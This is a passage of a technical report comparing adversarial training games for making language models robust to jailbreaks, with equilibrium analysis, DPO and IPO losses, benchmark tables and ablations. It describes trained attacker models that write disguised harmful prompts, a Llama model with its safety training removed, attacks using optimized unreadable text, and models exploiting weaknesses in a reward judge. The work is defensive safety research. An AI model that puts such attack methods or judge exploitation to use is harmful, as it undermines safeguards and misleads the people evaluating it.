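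The gibberish problem seems to come from the scoring scale rather than the zero-sum form. Self-RedTeam labels responses as harmful or harmless and as refusals or not. If its classifier labels nonsense as harmless, the attacker gains more from a harmful answer than from nonsense. The weakness is in the defender's reward, since a nonsensical reply to a benign prompt would earn the full reward. Liu and colleagues found that training on the game reward alone could make ordinary conversation worse, and they added supervised training on ordinary answers to prevent this.

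Swapping the criteria also has a drawback. The safety proof for the zero-sum game relies on the attacker sending whichever prompt hurts the defender most. AdvGame's attacker has no incentive to send a prompt that makes the defender fail in a way the attacker's own judge does not reward.

### The claim of a unique equilibrium

Paulus and colleagues state that AdvGame has exactly one Nash equilibrium when policies are tables of probabilities. Their argument is a form of backward induction:

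1. For a given class, request and prompt, the defender's problem does not involve the attacker's policy. The KL penalty makes it strongly concave, so it has one solution, π⋆(y | c, s, x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(R_def(c, s, x, y)/τ).
2. Given these replies, the attacker faces a separate problem for each request. It also has one solution, ρ⋆(x | c, s) ∝ ρ_ref(x | c, s) · exp(average of R_att(c, s, x, y) over π⋆ / τ).
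3. The pair (ρ⋆, π⋆) is therefore the only equilibrium.

The difficulty is in step 1, because the solution π⋆ depends on c and s but the defender sees only x. Paulus and colleagues acknowledge that the best behavior would require knowing the request and its class, which the defender has to infer from the prompt. They do not revise the equilibrium claim, so the consequences of this restriction discussed here are this report's analysis, not their result.

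Let w(c, s | x) be the probability that prompt x came from class c and request s. By Bayes' rule, it is proportional to how common the request is times ρ(x | c, s). The defender's best reply is then

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(average of R_def(c, s, x, y) over w(c, s | x) / τ)

The defender's best policy depends on the attacker's policy through w, and a modest change in the attacker's policy can reverse it. Suppose a prompt can come from either a harmful or a benign request, and the defender can either deflect or comply. The judge prefers the right reaction 90 percent of the time, the reference model gives both reactions equal probability, and τ is 0.1, the value used in AdvGame. The best reply then deflects 99 percent of the time if 60 percent of the prompt's uses come from harmful requests, but only 1 percent of the time if 40 percent do.

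**Existence.** An equilibrium still exists if prompts and responses have a maximum length and the rewards for faithful prompts are bounded. Because of its penalty, the attacker gives a positive probability to every faithful prompt that its reference model can write, so w is well defined and continuous in ρ. Each model has one best reply on these prompts, and Brouwer's theorem applies as in other regularized games. The equilibrium does not determine the defender's replies to prompts that are unfaithful to every request, since the attacker never sends them.

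**Uniqueness.** The game can have more than one equilibrium. Take two equally common benign requests and two vague prompts, each of which passes as faithful to both requests. The defender has two responses, each a partial answer to one of the requests. Suppose both judges score a response one point higher if it addresses the right request. This is a mild preference, since a Bradley-Terry judge with a one-point difference picks the higher-scoring response only 73 percent of the time.

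The attacker and defender now both gain if the defender can tell which request is meant. The attacker uses prompt 1 for request 1 and prompt 2 for request 2 with some probability, and the defender reads the prompts this way with some probability. With uniform reference models, these two probabilities satisfy the same equations as p and q in the agreement game, so there are three equilibria when τ is below 0.5. At τ = 0.1, the models almost always use this code in one equilibrium and the reverse code in another. In the third, the prompts carry no information and the defender guesses.

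The original argument holds if every prompt reveals its request and class, because w then puts all its weight on one possibility. The faithfulness check makes this more likely, since a prompt that preserves a harmful intent should not also preserve a benign one. However, the check can make mistakes, and the attacker's task is to make the two classes hard to tell apart. A large enough τ would also restore uniqueness, but, as usual, the models would learn less.

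### DPO and IPO losses

AdvGame does not fit the rewards separately. It trains each policy directly on verdicts, using one of two losses. For the defender, both depend on how much training has favored the winning response y_w over the losing response y_l, compared with the reference model:

h = log [π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)] − log [π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)]

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) minimizes the average of

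−log σ(τ · h), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z))

For a known reward R, the best policy satisfies τ · h = R(y_w) − R(y_l). Under the Bradley-Terry model, y_w wins with probability σ(R(y_w) − R(y_l)), so minimizing the loss fits the policy to the judge's verdicts without a separate reward model. The attacker's loss has the same form, with prompts in place of responses.

*Identity preference optimization* (IPO) does not assume a Bradley-Terry judge. Its standard loss is

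[h − 1/(2τ)]²

If the judge prefers one of two responses with probability P, the loss is lowest when the policy's log-ratio for that response over the other is (P − 1/2)/τ. The target is never more than 1/(2τ), or 5 at τ = 0.1. DPO's target is log[P/(1 − P)]/τ, which grows without limit as the judge becomes certain. (The loss printed for AdvGame has τ · h in place of h. At τ = 0.1 that would raise the value of h that the loss aims for from 5 to 50, so it may be a misprint.)

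DPO and IPO train the defender to behave differently when it can't tell whether a request is harmful. In the example with a 60 percent chance of a harmful request, deflection wins 58 percent of comparisons. A defender trained with DPO then deflects 96 percent of the time, slightly below the 99 percent that would maximize the average reward, because DPO averages the judge's probabilities rather than its scores. A defender trained with IPO deflects only 69 percent of the time, so it mixes its responses more evenly.

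In each training step, the attacker writes two prompts for a request, and the defender writes two responses to each faithful prompt. The defender's judge picks the better response to each prompt, and the attacker's judge then compares the two winning responses. The attacker thus trains against a slightly improved defender, an idea borrowed from the optimistic methods that extrapolate the opponent's next move. In an ablation, this choice slightly improved the final defender.

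### Moving averages of weights

The models that write these prompts and responses are not the ones that the losses update. AdvGame keeps a second copy of each network, whose weights are a moving average of the trained weights:

new average = (1 − γ) · old average + γ · current weights

The averaged copies generate the training text and are also the final models. They lag behind the models being trained, but this does no harm because DPO and IPO can learn from text that a somewhat different policy generated. The lag also keeps each model from reacting to every fluctuation in the other.

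Paulus and colleagues took the idea from Munos and colleagues, whose algorithm plays against a blend of the current policy and the reference model. Sampling from that blend exactly would require a sum over all possible responses, so the moving average serves as a rough substitute that takes less computation. Paulus and colleagues give a "decay rate" of γ = 0.95. If this means that each step keeps 95 percent of the old average, the initial model's share falls below 1 percent after about 100 steps, and the average is then a smoothed version of recent policies, not a blend with the reference. If γ = 0.95 instead goes into the formula as printed, the average follows the current weights almost immediately.

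A network with averaged weights does not generally produce the average of the original policies' probabilities, so the theorems about average play under no-regret learning do not apply to it.

### Results against Self-RedTeam

Paulus and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B as defenders. The attacker started from Qwen2.5-7B in the Qwen runs and from a version of Llama3.1-8B with its safety training removed in the Llama runs, because the ordinary Llama model refuses to write attacks. Besides DPO and IPO with moving averages, they tried GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that uses a numerical score for each response.

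The table's HarmBench, harmful WildJailbreak and DAN columns give the percentage of disguised harmful requests that succeeded. The benign WildJailbreak column gives the percentage of harmless requests, phrased to look like attacks, that the model answered. Arena-Hard measures general usefulness.

| Model and training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak, harmful | DAN | WildJailbreak, benign | Arena-Hard |
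|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, original | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 | 100.0 | 55.5 |
| Qwen, Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 41.1 | 36.3 | 98.4 | 52.2 |
| Qwen, AdvGame with DPO | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 | 94.4 | 61.3 |
| Qwen, AdvGame with IPO | 4.7 | 7.8 | 13.0 | 91.6 | 64.4 |
| Qwen, AdvGame with GRPO | 14.9 | 22.3 | 31.7 | 93.6 | 51.5 |
| Llama, original | 25.0 | 58.6 | 49.3 | 98.8 | 33.6 |
| Llama, Self-RedTeam | 14.9 | 11.5 | 32.3 | 72.8 | 13.6 |
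| Llama, AdvGame with DPO | 7.4 | 6.4 | 42.0 | 69.9 | 41.0 |
| Llama, AdvGame with IPO | 9.6 | 6.3 | 43.3 | 78.8 | 39.2 |
| Llama, AdvGame with GRPO | 1.7 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 45.6 | 20.7 |

On Qwen, AdvGame with DPO was much safer than Self-RedTeam and only slightly less compliant. It also did better against two automated attackers that repeatedly rewrite prompts, which succeeded 7 and 10 percent of the time, compared with 37 and 40 percent against Self-RedTeam. It did no better against an attack that adds optimized, often unreadable text, which succeeded 25 percent of the time against AdvGame and 23 percent against Self-RedTeam. This is unsurprising because the KL penalty keeps AdvGame's attacker close to natural language.

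The Llama results are more mixed. AdvGame with DPO cut successful attacks on HarmBench and WildJailbreak but barely reduced them on DAN. Compliance with benign WildJailbreak prompts fell from 98.8 to 69.9 percent, while compliance on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that contain alarming words, rose from 84.4 to 88.0 percent. The model had apparently learned to refuse prompts structured like attacks rather than prompts containing particular words.

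Paulus and colleagues blame the Llama attacker, which they think wrote too narrow a range of deceptive but benign prompts. As support, they point out that Self-RedTeam's compliance also fell on Llama, to 72.8 percent, but that figure comes from a model they trained with the public code. Liu and colleagues report 93.6 percent for their own Self-RedTeam version of Llama, and 52.8 percent for a variant that did not reason privately before answering. The test conditions differ somewhat, but a fall to around 70 percent doesn't seem inevitable with Llama, and the details of training evidently matter a lot. Using the retrained baseline may also exaggerate AdvGame's advantage in usefulness on Llama. The retrained model's score on AlpacaEval 2.0 fell from 29.9 to 13.1, whereas Liu and colleagues report a fall from 24.7 to 21.4 for theirs.

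### How much of the gain comes from the game?

AdvGame differs from Self-RedTeam in more than the attacker's reward. It also uses separate networks, pairwise verdicts, different losses, moving averages and a much larger judge. Each run could use more computation, up to 48 hours on 16 GPUs, compared with two to four hours on four GPUs of the same type for Self-RedTeam. Comparing the two systems therefore can't isolate the effect of making the game non-zero-sum.

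The ablations on Qwen suggest that the moving average matters most. Without it, AdvGame with DPO let through 19.9 percent of attacks on HarmBench instead of 4.7, and 49.5 percent on WildJailbreak instead of 8.5. Both of these higher rates are worse than those of Self-RedTeam, the zero-sum system, so separate judges, separate networks and pairwise verdicts were not enough to beat it on these tests without the moving average.

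With GRPO, however, generating text from the moving average raised the attack success rate from 14.9 to 33.6 percent on HarmBench and from 22.3 to 55.6 percent on WildJailbreak. Paulus and colleagues suggest that GRPO needs text from the current model, whereas DPO and IPO also work with older text.

They also replaced the pairwise judge with a *pointwise* one, which scores each response alone. Training rewards rose, which they took as a sign that the models were exploiting the judge's weaknesses. With GRPO, pairwise judging made the defender safer but noticeably less useful, so their main GRPO result uses the pointwise judge.

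Another AdvGame run kept the attacker fixed. Comparing against this run tests whether an opponent that learns is better than one that doesn't, but not whether the swapped rewards help. Testing the rewards would require negating the defender's reward and leaving everything else in AdvGame unchanged, which none of the ablations does.

Liu and colleagues compared training with and without a learning attacker in the zero-sum setting. On Qwen2.5-14B, training the defender alone on fixed prompts cut the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks from 74 to 51 percent, and self-play cut it to 27 percent. When they added supervised training on ordinary answers, the rate was 51 percent for the defender trained alone and 37 percent for self-play. Training without an attacker therefore achieved about half to two thirds of self-play's improvement. The rest may not all come from the attacker's learning, because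 the defender trained alone saw only plain requests, never rewritten ones.

A defense can be strong without an attacker model. RR, a 2024 method that changes a model's internal representations of harmful content, let through 7.3 percent of attacks on HarmBench and 6.9 percent on WildJailbreak, about the same as AdvGame on Llama. On DAN, it let through only 1 percent. But RR answered only 48 percent of benign WildJailbreak prompts and scored 22 on Arena-Hard, compared with 41 for AdvGame. RR started from a slightly older model, Llama3-8B. In this comparison, AdvGame's advantage is that it preserves more of the model's usefulness.

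Paulus and colleagues did not measure a Nash gap, so their results don't establish how close the models came to an equilibrium. Training a new challenger for each final model would have tested this. The benchmark attacks can't replace that test because they have a different payoff. The trained attacker's success rate can't replace it either. The attacker succeeded 56 percent of the time against the original Qwen and 11 percent against its own defender. One would expect this drop from a better defender, but it doesn't rule out that a further change in the attacker would increase its payoff.

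### Other attacker-defender games

Zheng, Guo and colleagues, in *Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games*, had earlier proposed a game between an adversarial agent that generates prompts and a defensive agent that answers them. They were concerned with more than jailbreaks, because alignment training usually relies on prompts collected in advance, which can't cover every situation in which a model could improve.

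"Non-zero-sum" can also describe a game inside a single model. *AGD* (Adversarial Game Defense; Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2025) adds two small networks that adjust the activity of selected attention heads while the model processes a request. One pushes the activity toward helpfulness and the other toward harmlessness, and the model uses a weighted sum of the two adjustments. Pan and colleagues call this a variable-sum game. It resembles the joint-answer game more than AdvGame, because both players contribute to a single output and neither is an attacker. Pan and colleagues describe the end point as a Nash equilibrium, but the inner loop optimizes each adjustment as if the other were absent, so its convergence doesn't mean that either adjustment is a best reply to the other.

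In joint training, attackers tend to settle on a few tricks, and defenders forget how to handle old ones. *DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) extends MAGIC to address both problems. It sorts attacks into 120 combinations of topic and style and gives the attacker a bonus for using rare combinations. It also stores successful attacks and keeps testing the defender on those that still seem dangerous. This resembles fictitious play, except that DACE gradually discounts the older part of the opponent's record.

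Yu and colleagues write that the attacker's bonuses make the game general-sum. If a bonus depended only on the attacker's prompt, the game would still be strategically equivalent to a zero-sum one. But DACE's variety bonus doubles when the attack succeeds, so it also depends on the defender's response, and the equivalence no longer holds.

On Qwen2.5-7B, DACE's defender let through 6.8 percent of harmful WildJailbreak prompts, compared with 19.8 percent for MAGIC and 44.2 percent for Self-RedTeam. It answered 99.4 percent of the benign prompts. On Llama3.1-8B it let through 11.8 percent of harmful prompts and answered 96.0 percent of benign ones, so Llama can become much safer without AdvGame's loss of compliance, though Yu and colleagues did not compare DACE with AdvGame. The model that scored these tests also supplied the training reward, but DACE still did better than MAGIC when two other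 judges scored the responses.

The experiments also illustrate why a low attack success rate during training is poor evidence of equilibrium. After 300 steps, MAGIC's attacker succeeded only 4 percent of the time against its own defender. Against four models that it had not trained with, its success rate fell from 44 percent at step 150 to 14 percent at step 300, below the 33 percent of an untrained attacker. The attacker had become weak, so its failures were little evidence of the defender's strength. DACE's attacker reached 68 percent against the same four models.

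Yu and colleagues then matched DACE attackers and defenders from different stages of training. Later attackers did better against every defender, and later defenders did better against every attacker. An early attacker could therefore have raised its success rate by switching to a later attacker's policy, which suggests that the early pairs were not at an equilibrium. The same comparison can't show whether the final pair was at an equilibrium, because there is no later attacker to test against the final defender.
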